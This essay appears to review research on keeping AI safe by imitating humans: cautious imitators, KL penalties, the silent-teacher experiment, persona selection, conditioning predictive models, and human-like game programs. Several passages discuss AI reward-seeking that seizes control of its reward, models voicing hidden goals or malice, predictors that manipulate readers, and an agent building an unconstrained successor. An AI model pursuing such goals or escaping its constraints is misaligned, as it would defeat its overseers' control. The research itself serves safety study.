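If any leading model gives an action zero probability, the machine will never take that action on its own initiative. An ordinary Bayesian predictor would average the models instead, so it would sometimes take such an action.

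Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's first main theorem limits the questions. Write θ for the probability of asking at a given step, |A| for the number of available actions and w for the weight that the true model of the demonstrator had at the start. Then

expected sum of θ³ over all future steps ≤ |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

The right-hand side is finite, so the machine cannot keep asking at a steady rate. If it asked on 1% of steps forever, the cubes would have an infinite sum. It may still ask infinitely many questions if they become rare enough. For example, the bound allows a probability of 1/√t at step t, which would mean about 2,000 questions in the first million steps.

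The other main theorem concerns events that would have been unlikely if the demonstrator had acted the whole time. As long as the true model is among the leaders, the machine chooses any given action by itself no more often than the demonstrator would. With probability θ it asks the demonstrator, who may then choose that action. The theorem rests on the resulting bound, which is that the action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would have been under the demonstrator. These factors multiply from step to step, but they shrink towards 1 as the questions become rarer.

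For an event with probability p under the demonstrator, over t steps, the resulting limit on its probability under the imitator is

t²s / [log(t²s / 27p) − 3 log log(1 + t^(2/3) s^(1/3) / 3p^(1/3))]³

where s is the right-hand side of the first theorem. As p falls towards zero, so does the limit, but very slowly. Once p is tiny, squaring it (from one in a million to one in a trillion, say) only makes the limit about eight times smaller. The limit applies to cases in which the true model stays among the leaders throughout, and the chance that it ever drops out is at most α/w.

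Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the machine on a toy problem in which a travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients. A client would quit if they had good statistical evidence of getting the wrong sort of restaurant. The machine had about half a million models of how the agent picks restaurants, and α was 10⁻¹⁴. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which called for a recommendation, the machine queried the agent about 487 times on average. No client quit in any of 20 runs.

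The guarantees are far weaker than this performance. If the half-million models start with equal weight, the first theorem's limit for the toy problem is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The second theorem's limit stays above 1, and so rules nothing out, unless the demonstrator's probability of causing the event is less than one in a number with more than 10¹⁹ digits. In practice, the second theorem is most useful for events that the demonstrator would never cause. Those stay at probability zero as long as the true model stays among the leaders.

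The theorems allow any environment and a demonstrator who acts partly at random, but they need some assumptions. The true model must be on the list, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit is infeasible in many contexts. The designer must set α well below w, without knowing w. The theorem about unlikely events also requires that neither the world nor the demonstrator behaves differently depending on who chose the earlier actions. This is demanding for a human demonstrator, because someone who has to answer one question every few weeks, about a correspondence they haven't been following, may not choose as they would have if they had written all the earlier letters.

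Computation is a bigger obstacle. A list broad enough to contain a model of a human being might include every program up to some length, and each extra bit of length doubles the number of programs. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda show that the machine is computable if the list contains only programs that run fast enough, but a computable machine can still need far too much computation to run in practice. Nobody has built one for anything like human behaviour.

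### Why a KL penalty can fail

The guarantees so far cover pure imitators, not models that companies later train for reward. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues prove that the KL penalty in that later training may not preserve the safety of the original imitation.

The KL divergence of a new policy from a base model, over a whole episode, is the average of

ln(new policy's probability of the episode / base model's probability of the episode)

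across the episodes that the new policy produces. Suppose the base model does something strange in one episode out of 1,000. A new policy that does the strange thing every time, and otherwise carries on as the base model would, makes each of those episodes 1,000 times as likely. Its divergence is ln 1000, or about 6.9. Researchers call the unit a nat. The policy pays the 6.9 nats once, however long the episode lasts. If the episode is 1,000 words long, that is about 0.007 nats per word, which would look like very close imitation.

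*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) interprets the base model as a source of prior probabilities for what to write, and the reward as evidence that updates them. Strong enough evidence outweighs any prior that isn't zero. So if the base model gives a strange behaviour even a small probability, and the behaviour earns a high enough reward, training with a KL penalty will favour it.

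The designer cares how far the new policy is from the people whom the base model imitates. That divergence can be large even if the new policy's divergence from the base model and the base model's divergence from the people are both small. If the people would never do the strange thing, a base model that gives it a probability of 1/1000 is still an excellent imitation, since its expected loss is only about 0.001 higher than a perfect imitator's. The new policy is 6.9 nats from the base model, but its divergence from the people is infinite because it does something they would never do.

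A better predictor would not necessarily solve the problem by giving strange behaviour less probability. Cohen and colleagues' main theorem shows that even an ideal Bayesian predictor using the universal prior, which favours short programs, has the same weakness whenever something happens for the first time.

Any model of human behaviour has a twin that behaves identically until the calendar shows 2030 and then pursues reward by whatever plan works best. The twin's program is longer, because it has to recognise the date, define the reward and search for a plan. If that takes 20 extra bits, the predictor initially gives the twin about a millionth of the original's weight. No data from before 2030 can change this ratio, since the two make the same predictions until then. When 2030 arrives, the predictor therefore still gives ruthless reward-seeking a probability of about one in a million. On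 its own, the predictor would almost never act that way, but a reinforcement learner can make this behaviour certain with a KL divergence from the predictor of about 14 nats.

The theorem covers any event that has never happened before and any score that a program can compute. It gives an upper bound on the KL divergence needed for near-maximal reward, and this bound is small when the event and the score are simple to describe. The bound doesn't depend on how safely the imitated people behaved. Concluding that the result is dangerous requires a further assumption that the only ways to get near-maximal reward permanently are unsafe, such as taking control of the reward signal. Cohen and colleagues consider this assumption plausible for capable agents in the real world.

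This bears on Cohen and Hutter's reply to Krueger, which relied on the extra complexity of a model in which people plan optimally only in special contexts. The theorem quantifies that extra complexity. It makes the model improbable, which is enough to reassure someone who runs only the imitator, but a reinforcement learner can still behave as the model predicts without exceeding its KL budget.

More training data helps very little. As the record grows, more events have precedents, so the simplest unprecedented event takes longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of its shortest description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, even the logarithm of the logarithm of the time elapsed. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions however much data their developers collect.

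KL divergence is a better measure than total variation distance, the alternative examined. Limiting total variation distance instead makes only reward-maximising actions more probable, even if the base policy imitates people perfectly.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B, which is much weaker than the models of late 2026. The base model played a student in a conversation. A copy trained by reinforcement learning played the teacher and earned reward when a separate program rated the student's replies as positive in tone. The researchers gave the teacher a fixed KL budget for each episode of 256 tokens (words or fragments of words) and enforced it more strictly than is usual in industry.

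The teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then tended to say nothing too. The rating program scored an empty reply as neutral, which was half the maximum score, and empty replies are so short that many fit into one episode. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more of them. It used most of the budget near the start. After a few blank exchanges, the base model itself predicted more blanks, so continuing used almost none of the budget.

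A budget of 10 nats allows a trained model to always do something that the base model does in only about one in 22,000 episodes. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who has just written "I didn't want to bother you." If they're right, the trained teacher was within 10 nats of the base model but further than that from the people whose writing the base model was trained to predict. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 chose the base model's teacher over the 10-nat teacher about 85% of the time, and over the 20-nat teacher about 89% of the time.

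They also lengthened the conversations without raising the total budget, which left fewer nats per word. The teacher still gave empty replies about as often as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more often with 20. Keeping the average divergence per word low is therefore a poor way to keep behaviour human.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is a simple behaviour, and the base model did not readily rule it out, as the theory predicts. But its simplicity does not come from being the best way to earn reward. The teacher's silence was also far from catastrophic, and nothing in the experiment resembled a plan to seize control of the reward.

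In an online discussion of the paper by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, one reader questioned whether imitation is the weaker approach, since a machine that can extrapolate what counts as a reward in a new situation can perhaps extrapolate what counts as normal behaviour equally well. Another reader replied that reward extends further than behaviour does, because people might gladly reward a machine for curing malaria even if they would not have taken the same steps themselves. That seems right, and it makes the problem harder, because steps towards a cure and steps towards disaster can both be unlike anything in the data.

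### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose measuring the KL penalty from the cautious imitator of 2022 instead of an ordinary predictor. As long as the true model of the demonstrator is among the leading models, that imitator's probability for any action is no higher than the demonstrator's own. A smaller number in the denominator makes the divergence larger, so a policy within 10 nats of the cautious imitator must also be within 10 nats of the demonstrator. Any finite limit on the divergence therefore rules out actions the demonstrator would never take.

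In many situations, the cautious imitator's probabilities sum to much less than 1, so no policy will be close to it. The machine must then be allowed not to act, and ideally it would ask a person for help. The remedy also has the same requirements as the 2022 theorems, including a list that contains the true model. Cohen and colleagues call the method intractable. They think training several models and comparing them might be a step towards it, but they are reluctant to endorse that where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every important possibility. They also accept that a machine held this close to human conduct might never reach the highest levels of ability.

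Even a perfect version would protect only against what the demonstrators never do. If one demonstrator in 1,000 would commit fraud when the opportunity arose, a policy that always commits fraud is only about 6.9 nats from one that imitates the demonstrators. Reinforcement learning with a budget of 10 nats could therefore produce a policy that always commits fraud. Choosing the demonstrators carefully matters at least as much as the mathematics, and no one has chosen them for a base model trained on everything people have written.

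### Later work: yielding to mentors and comparing models

Cohen has since worked on a design that doesn't rely on imitation for most of the machine's behavior. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a reinforcement learner whose real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but which assigns some probability to a reward of −L, where L is very large. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and, by its own estimate, a lot to lose. Whenever its expected future reward falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a trusted mentor, who may be a person or another program.

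If the agent gives probability q to receiving −L forever after, its expected reward is at most 1 − (L + 1)q. With L at one million, a probability of two in a million is enough to make the agent defer to the mentor. An open-minded Bayesian agent gives at least a small probability to this outcome following any event that has never happened before, and the probability is larger for events that a short program can describe. So if L is large enough compared with the complexity of an event, the agent will never cause that event before a mentor has.

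The agent also hands control to a mentor at random times, to learn what its mentors know. It does this with 10% probability at step 1,000, falling to 1% at step one million. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost every step. In familiar situations it can pursue reward in ways that no mentor would think of, which the 2022 imitator cannot do.

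But the agent treats good and terrible surprises alike, so it cannot be the first to do something that is simple to describe but beyond its mentors' abilities. Describing a harm such as "deceives the public" might take a very long program, and L would have to double with every bit added to that program. The agent is also uncomputable, and Ebtekar and Cohen warn that it might build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

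*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method that designers can use with existing models. Like the cautious imitator, it relies on agreement between models. The designer has several models and assumes that s of them are safe, without knowing which. The method picks a model at random, draws an answer from it, and finds the probability each model gives that answer. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all of them. If it rejects the answer, it tries again, and after R failed attempts it declines to answer.

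Suppose two of three models are safe, and the third always gives the same malicious answer, which the others would never give. The two lowest probabilities for that answer are both zero, so the method never accepts it. In general, the risk of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. Kalai and colleagues tested the method with three image sources, one of which hid a made-up credit card number in its pictures. Picking a source at random would give a doctored picture a third of the time, but their method returned none in 30 trials. It declined to answer in 37% of the trials when allowed one attempt, and in none when allowed four.

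Consensus might not have stopped the silent teacher. If several base models learn from much the same text, they may all assign silence the same undeserved probability, and the method suppresses only what the models disagree about. The method also needs safe models that often assign similar probabilities to the same answers, but two harmless language models may have almost no long answers in common because they phrase things differently. Kalai and colleagues note that this overlap can shrink exponentially with length. The method is better suited to yes-or-no decisions and chemical formulas than to the long, open-ended work people would want an imitation of a person to do.

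## Does learning to predict everything people have written produce something like a person?

The cautious imitator proposed in 2022 is still theoretical, but companies have built many base models. Cohen and Hutter assumed that a machine predicting people would reason roughly as well as people do. If good prediction requires abilities that no person has, that assumption is doubtful, and a base model could be much less like a person than its text suggests.

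### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can take more intelligence than producing it. He was replying to some people who claimed in early 2023 that a language model could never become smarter than the people whose text it learned from.

A web page might list products of two primes, with the primes after each product. One line reads "3599, 59, 61". The writer picked 59 and 61 and multiplied them, which is easy. A language model reads from left to right, so to predict the primes it has to factor 3599, which is harder.

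The smaller factor can't exceed the square root of 3599, which is just under 60, and there are 17 primes below 60. A model that has learned this but cannot divide might give each of these primes a probability of 1/17, for a loss of ln 17 (about 2.8). A model that can factor gives 59 a probability of 1 and has a loss of zero. Training therefore rewards factoring, even though writing the page required no factoring.

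Yudkowsky didn't expect GPT to manage this with large primes, and few web pages look like this one. But ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper reports what an experiment found, and the model has to predict the finding without running the experiment. Someone may spend an hour on a rap verse that the model must predict word by word, with a fixed amount of computation for each word. People make mistakes without trying, but predicting a particular person's mistakes takes detailed knowledge of that person. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who can play an error-prone character without being error-prone herself.

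The order of the text matters a lot here. If the page listed the primes before the product, the model would only have to multiply. Tom Shlomi commented on the post that texts often give an outcome before the events that led to it. A chess record might name the winner first, and predicting the moves then requires some idea of how games are won. Another commenter, titotal, thought such a model would still be learning how humans play, and that a program built to win at chess would easily beat it. titotal's point is about efficiency, since computation used to model a grandmaster's habits isn't available for finding better moves. Models can still sometimes outperform the people they copied.

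Yudkowsky draws two conclusions that need separate arguments. The first is that the task of predicting text doesn't stop at human level, so a model can keep improving its score after it has matched the people who wrote the text. This bears on whether an imitator would be only about as dangerous as a person. He also concludes that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking as humans do, because their task is different from being a human and harder. That affects whether people could anticipate an imitator's behaviour by imagining themselves in its place.

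### Must a predictor of people think differently from people?

In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit agreed that predicting human text is a task without a ceiling, but disputed that this leads to inhuman thinking. Kulveit argued that human brains also learn partly by prediction, reducing their errors about what the senses will report next, and that this task has no ceiling either. For example, a friend of Kulveit's who worked on the data behind the discovery of the Higgs boson had to learn to predict the combined results of a vast number of particle collisions. Kulveit concluded that if a task without a ceiling led to inhuman thinking, humans would think inhumanly too.

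According to Kulveit, people and GPTs differ in the data they predict, how their brains or networks are built, and the limits on their resources. A system with limited resources has to prioritise some predictions over others. Working out which nonsense word a person is about to invent would waste those resources. But the easiest way to predict a systematic mistake, such as a child's habit of forgetting to carry the one, may be to go through the same faulty steps. Limited resources can therefore lead a model to use human methods for some predictions and different methods for others.

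Yudkowsky answered that the post was a response to people who thought imitation limited ability, not an argument that the tasks humans evolved to solve are easier in principle than predicting text. Yudkowsky agreed that such a claim would be false. This answer doesn't weaken the first conclusion, but it removes much of the support for the second. As a later reviewer of the post observed, anyone arguing for different thinking has to show that the task is different, and it hardly matters whether the task is harder.

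Paul Christiano thought we can learn little about a model from the difficulty of its task if the model is far from perfect at it. His example is a game of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but in an unbreakable code. Perfect play requires breaking the code, which makes the game harder than proving a famous theorem. A player who ignores the code and picks at random still wins a third of the time. Existing models are also far from perfect prediction, so we can infer little about what they contain from what a perfect predictor would need.

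Christiano nevertheless agreed that GPTs are best thought of as predictors, and expected them to think in ways very unlike humans. He saw it as an open question whether a model's most useful thinking is the work it does to predict what a person would say, or the reasoning it writes out as its prediction. You could ask a model to forecast the outcome of a news story directly, or ask it to write out a person's step-by-step reasoning about the story, ending in a forecast. If the second forecast is better, much of the model's ability comes from copying steps that work for the model for the same reasons they work for people.

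In 2023 Christiano thought each method had advantages, but that copying human steps was usually more useful for work people would pay for. A model near the limit of predictive ability would have almost no use for the human steps, but Christiano expected AI to transform the world well before any model reached that limit. This seems to me the most useful way to frame the dispute, because it turns a claim about all predictors into a question that experiments can answer for a particular model. It also gives designers who want human-like reasoning a goal, which is to preserve the model's reliance on the written-out steps.

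Evidence from inside the networks doesn't settle whether they are like people. Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* discusses how Claude, the AI company Anthropic's language model, predicts where a line of text will break. Anthropic's researchers found that the network represents the number of characters so far as positions on helices in a six-dimensional space, and compares quantities by rotating them. People don't count letters that way, at least consciously, but neuroscientists describe equally strange geometry in the brain cells that track a person's location. Alexander argues more broadly that a training goal doesn't appear in the thoughts it produces. For example, evolution selected people for reproducing, but they do arithmetic without thinking about reproduction.

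### One author, many characters

Even if a base model reasons somewhat as people do, it doesn't resemble any particular person. In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus called a predictive model a "simulator" and compared it to a set of physical laws. Physics doesn't have the goals of the animals that live under it, and a model can likewise continue a text by a saint or a swindler without being either. janus agreed with Yudkowsky that a predictor could surpass the people it learns from, writing that a thing able to predict everything would be "more formidable than any demonstrator it predicts".

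Yudkowsky ends his post by rejecting the word "simulator" as well as "imitator". He argues that people don't predict how a flint handaxe will chip by becoming like flint and then working out which handaxe to be. For a model that has to predict strangers, the hardest part may be working out who is talking. This is a fair warning against picturing a crowd of complete human minds inside the network. The simulator view doesn't need that picture, because its main claim is that the model and the character need separate descriptions.

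Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop this view for commercial AI assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that during prediction training, a model learns to play many characters, including real people, fictional people and fictional AIs. Later training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. All three work at Anthropic, and most of their evidence concerns models that have had this later training.

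Some evidence comes from surprising effects of training. When researchers trained a model to answer simple programming requests with insecure code, it also began to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues' explanation is that this training makes the model more likely to act like the sort of character who would slip security holes into someone's code, and such a character may be malicious elsewhere too. The wider malice does not appear when the user's request explicitly asks for insecure code, which fits this explanation because the same answers then suggest only obedience. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model replied in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

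Assistants also describe themselves as human even when nobody has trained them to. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver an order in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

A darker example relates to Branwen's story about a model that comes to play a villainous AI. Researchers began a Claude Opus 4 response with a private thought about not revealing a secret goal, and left the model to fill in the goal. It filled in making paperclips, the stock example of a disastrous goal in writing about AI. Marks and colleagues find it very implausible that later training gave Claude this goal, so the model probably took it from what people have written about AI. The researchers set up the story themselves, which fits Cohen and Hutter's claim that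 someone would have to, though half a sentence was enough to do it.

All this is good evidence that the text a model produces follows human patterns of character. It is weaker evidence about how the model produces that text, because an alien predictor playing a person well would output the same text. The studies of internal activity help a little. Marks and colleagues report that some patterns of activity accompany flattery or sarcasm in human writing, and that artificially adding these patterns makes the Assistant flatter or mock. So the network uses some of the same concepts for the Assistant as for people in its training text. This doesn't rule out an alien predictor, since a novelist also uses the same concepts for heroes and villains and may still have plans that none of the characters share.

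Marks and colleagues leave open whether the model has plans of its own. It may be like an alien creature that plays the Assistant for its own reasons, or like a computer's operating system, where only the character running on it has goals. They think either picture could be closer to the truth. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter account of the work, adds that longer training after the prediction stage might make future models less like characters.

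### Asking for excellent human work

If a base model can imitate anyone in the written record, a user could ask it to imitate somebody excellent. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes getting useful work from a predictor by prompting it for the best research that humans would produce, with AI safety research as the main example.

"Conditioning Predictive Models" compares the training data to footage from a camera. The camera is the whole process that carries events in the world onto the internet and then into the training set, and the model learns to predict what the camera will record. A prompt serves as text the camera has already recorded, and the model continues it with whatever would most probably follow. A user could describe a researcher starting a project and ask for the report written a year later. To predict that report well, the model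 has to predict the work that went into it.

A prompt can describe only the observable features of a document. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that there was unfortunately no single solution. This was a sensible prediction, because a page with that title probably wouldn't contain one. When they presented the document as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model wrote an introduction promising a full solution. The second prompt produced a more serious attempt, but a report that promises a solution might still not contain one.

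The plan's worst problem is that the author of an excellent document may not be human. Hubinger and colleagues point out that an exceptionally strong chess game in 1990 was almost certainly played between people, but by 2022 such a game almost certainly involved at least one machine. They also had GPT-3.5 write an article about the future of AI. It ended with a statement that an AI had written it, although the model's later training may have encouraged that.

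Suppose AIs write 1% of the documents of some kind, and an AI is 50 times as likely as a person to produce one as good as the prompt describes. Out of 10,000 documents, people wrote 9,900 and AIs wrote 100. If one in 1,000 human documents is this good, people wrote about 10 good ones. One in 20 AI documents is then this good, so AIs wrote 5. The chance that an AI wrote any given good document is therefore 5 in 15, or about a third. If the user asks for something even better, the AI's advantage will probably be larger, and so will the chance that an AI wrote it.

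Hubinger and colleagues think it is fairly safe for a model to predict text by people, even unusual people, but not text by AIs. They worry most about a case where the most likely source of an astonishing document is a hostile superintelligence that wrote it to manipulate its readers. The model's best guess at such a document could do harm even if the model isn't superintelligent and has never seen such a document, as long as it can represent the possibility that such AIs exist.

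In their reply to Branwen, Cohen and Hutter assumed that the model was predicting a human author. Hubinger and colleagues describe a case in which that assumption fails even though the model predicts faithfully, because its best prediction is that the author isn't human.

### How far the prompts can go

One remedy is to describe a world in which powerful AI is unlikely. The prompt could mention a disaster that destroyed computer chip factories, or a nuclear war that some safety researchers survived. But the model may give some probability to a hidden superintelligence already existing. Suppose that probability is one in 10,000, and the model assumes that such an AI could fake any evidence. If the prompt describes something that people would produce with a probability of one in a million, the hidden AI is about 100 times as probable as the human explanation. Adding reassuring details only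 makes the human explanation less probable, because the AI could have faked those too.

Designers could instead train a model only on text from before powerful AI, or remove all AI-written text from the data. A model trained only on old text would be ignorant of recent work. Removal has to be nearly perfect, because any AI text that gets through is evidence to the model that AIs write some of the text it predicts. Even perfect removal may not be enough, because a hostile AI could persuade people to write text that serves its goals.

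The model's predictions can also cause problems when people act on them. If investors trust a model that predicts a fall in share prices, they may sell and cause the fall. A model that took this effect into account could score well by selecting self-fulfilling predictions. Hubinger and colleagues consider this dangerous even in a model whose only objective is accuracy, because the most predictable futures are not generally good ones. They conclude that the predicted world should contain no powerful AIs, not even friendly ones.

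Hubinger and colleagues' last suggestion is that users never ask for work beyond what the model can do, since this makes the model more likely to attribute the work to an AI without improving the result. They also accept that the whole approach is limited to what people could have achieved without help from AI. They picture a group of very capable people working in perfect conditions for perhaps five years. If a task is beyond any conceivable human society, a good predictor will almost certainly attribute the work to an AI.

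This is a high limit, and Hubinger and colleagues hope that work below it would be enough to make the next, stronger models safe. But it limits only what a model can do safely, because training can reward abilities that no human author used, as Yudkowsky's prime numbers show. If a model had abilities above the limit, careful prompting would give no safe way to use them, but an impatient user could still ask for them.

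### When the record is no longer human

Hubinger and colleagues warned in January 2023 that AIs would write more of the internet, and that models would then be more likely to attribute any given text to an AI. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that by August 2026, about 24% of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The estimate is based on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that AI companies use for training, and is corrected for the errors of AI-text detectors. The share was near zero before 2022. It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

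Other estimates vary widely, mostly because they count different things. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages collected in July 2026, and on over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They reported what one detector flagged, without the corrections that Visokay and colleagues made.

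Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* estimates that AI writes about half of newly published articles, a share that has barely changed since early 2025. Graphite counted only articles and lists, while Bestvater and colleagues also included forums and home pages. Search Engine Journal attributes most of the gap between their estimates to this difference. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) notes that many articles are written partly by people and partly by AI, so human and AI writing can't be cleanly separated.

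These figures make the illustrative 1% look out of date. The table shows the chance that an AI wrote a document of the requested quality, for different shares of AI text and different sizes of the AI's advantage over human authors.

| AI's share of all documents | AI equally likely to be this good | AI 5 times as likely | AI 50 times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 34% |
| 10% | 10% | 36% | 85% |
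| 24% | 24% | 61% | 94% |

The relevant share of AI text is the share among documents of the kind the user requests. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 11.6% of pages from the most widely linked sites and 27.5% of pages from the least linked. Bestvater and colleagues' detector flagged about 1% of pages on American university and government domains, but it also flagged up to 0.6% of university pages from before ChatGPT existed. A model asked for a page from a university's site therefore starts with a much lower chance of imitating AI text than one asked for a page from anywhere. Hubinger and colleagues suggested labelling training documents with their true addresses and dates, which would let users make such requests precisely.

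Most AI text on the web today is presumably harmless, and very little of it comes from anything like a hostile superintelligence. But it poses a more immediate problem for the claim that a base model does only what people do. A perfect predictor of the 2026 web would write as an AI, or as a person with an AI editor, on about a quarter of its pages. Much of that text comes from assistants that companies trained further after they had learned to predict text, often with reinforcement learning, so a base model that learns from it is partly imitating machines that learned to earn high scores.

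The influence can also build up across generations of models. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* gives the example of a model that finds a good explanation of a formula. People learn the explanation from a chatbot and repeat it in papers and blogs, and the next model trains on those. Training then strengthens whatever computation produced the explanation, even though no one scored the model on its effects. A filter for AI-written text would miss this because people wrote the papers.

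Filters also miss plenty of plain AI text. One detector that Visokay and colleagues tested caught only about 15% of the AI-written samples in languages other than English. Text archived before November 2022 is the safest source for imitating people alone, but the supply is fixed, and a model trained only on it would have no record of anything people have discovered since.

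## What have machines that imitate people achieved?

Games provide much cleaner data for imitation than the web does. A game server stores every position and move, usually with the players' ratings, so researchers can measure how closely a program copies people and, separately, how well it plays. The famous Go results are no longer recent, but they show how much these two measurements can differ.

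### Go, with and without human games

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional Go player on a full-sized board, began by learning to imitate human players. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict a strong player's next move. It correctly predicted 57.0% of the moves in a separate test set, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier network.

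They then trained a copy of this network by reinforcement learning. The copy played against earlier versions of itself, and training strengthened the moves that led to wins. It beat the original imitator in more than 80% of their games. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program of the time, even though it didn't look ahead at all and Pachi ran 100,000 simulations before each move. The best earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

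The finished AlphaGo also searched through possible continuations before choosing a move. The imitator was better than its stronger copy at suggesting which moves to examine. Silver and colleagues think this is because people consider a variety of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none, and in March 2016 a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

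The next program, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started it from random moves. Before each move, it ran a search of 1,600 simulations, guided by its network. Training then pushed the network's probabilities towards the moves the search had favoured, which made the next search stronger. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

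A second network had the same design as AlphaGo Zero but learned to predict expert moves. It was better at predicting what people would do, yet AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. AlphaGo Zero came to play better than humans, and less like them. It rediscovered several corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer variations that nobody had known. It was also very late to learn "ladders", a way of capturing stones that is among the first things human players learn.

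### Playing chess like an ordinary person

Chess programs have been stronger than any person since about 2005, and researchers have also asked whether a program can play like an ordinary person. The obvious method is to weaken a strong program. McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, using games from the website Lichess. They limited how far ahead Stockfish, then the computer champion, could search, and the resulting versions chose the same move as the human player 33–41% of the time. All of them predicted strong players better than weak ones, and the strongest versions were the best predictors for players at almost every level.

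Leela, an open-source chess program that learns by playing itself, matched at most 46% of human moves. Each version predicted the moves of players at different levels about equally well. Handicapping these programs made them easier to beat but did not make them play like weaker people. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to make a powerful optimiser human-like by limiting its abilities.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues had more success with imitation. Their system, Maia, consists of nine networks, each trained on 12 million games between players in one band of ratings. The networks matched 46–53% of players' moves, and each did best on players rated close to those it was trained on. They also predicted serious mistakes better than Leela did. Adding a small amount of search, which finds better moves that people often don't play, lowered accuracy by 5–10 percentage points.

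*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that the current version, Maia-3, matches 57.1% of human moves. The original Maia matches 51.6% on the same test. No program could reach 100%, because players of equal skill make different choices. If 60% of them would capture a pawn in some position and 40% would castle, a program that always predicts the capture is right 60% of the time, and it can't do better without knowing more about the player. So the 43% of Maia-3's moves that don't match may still be like human ones.

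Some of the remaining errors occur because the program lacks relevant information. Maia-3 doesn't use the clock, and its training data exclude moves made once either player was down to the last 30 seconds. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) describes a model of the same size that does use the clock. It beats Maia-3 by 1.34 percentage points over 1.49 million positions, and by 4.92 points when the player is very short of time. Scrambling the model's time information removes 4.3 of those 4.92 points. Players choose moves differently when they panic, and an imitator without clock information has to average their panicked and calm play.

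### Diplomacy, where people have to want to work with you

In a two-player game such as Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a program that learns to play perfectly against itself can match any opponent. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players move at once and compete for territory on a map of Europe, and it is very hard to win without help from rivals. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains why self-play isn't enough here, even with unlimited computing power. Players could cooperate through countless conventions, and people use only a few of them. For example, programs that developed a language by talking to each other would almost certainly not arrive at English.

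Their solution starts with a network that imitates human players, then searches for high-scoring moves, with a KL penalty for straying from that network. The search maximises

expected score − λ × (KL divergence from the human policy)

where λ sets how much straying costs. If the other players' behaviour stays fixed, the best policy gives each move a probability proportional to

(human probability of the move) × exp(expected score / λ)

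Suppose people choose between two moves and play a surprise attack 10% of the time, even though attacking would raise their expected score by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The value of λ determines how often the program attacks.

| λ | Probability of the attack |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 23% |
| 0.03 | 76% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% |

Search had made Maia worse at predicting people's moves, but search with a penalty like this doesn't have to. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) found that in Diplomacy, search with λ set to 0.1 predicted human moves as accurately as the pure imitator did, and scored much higher in the game.

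Bakhtin and colleagues called their agent Diplodocus. When it predicts the players' moves, it draws the value of λ at random to allow for some people playing by habit and others calculating carefully. For most of the game, it then chooses its own move with λ at only 0.0001. Diplodocus therefore predicts human-like play from others, but its own moves are only loosely tied to human play.

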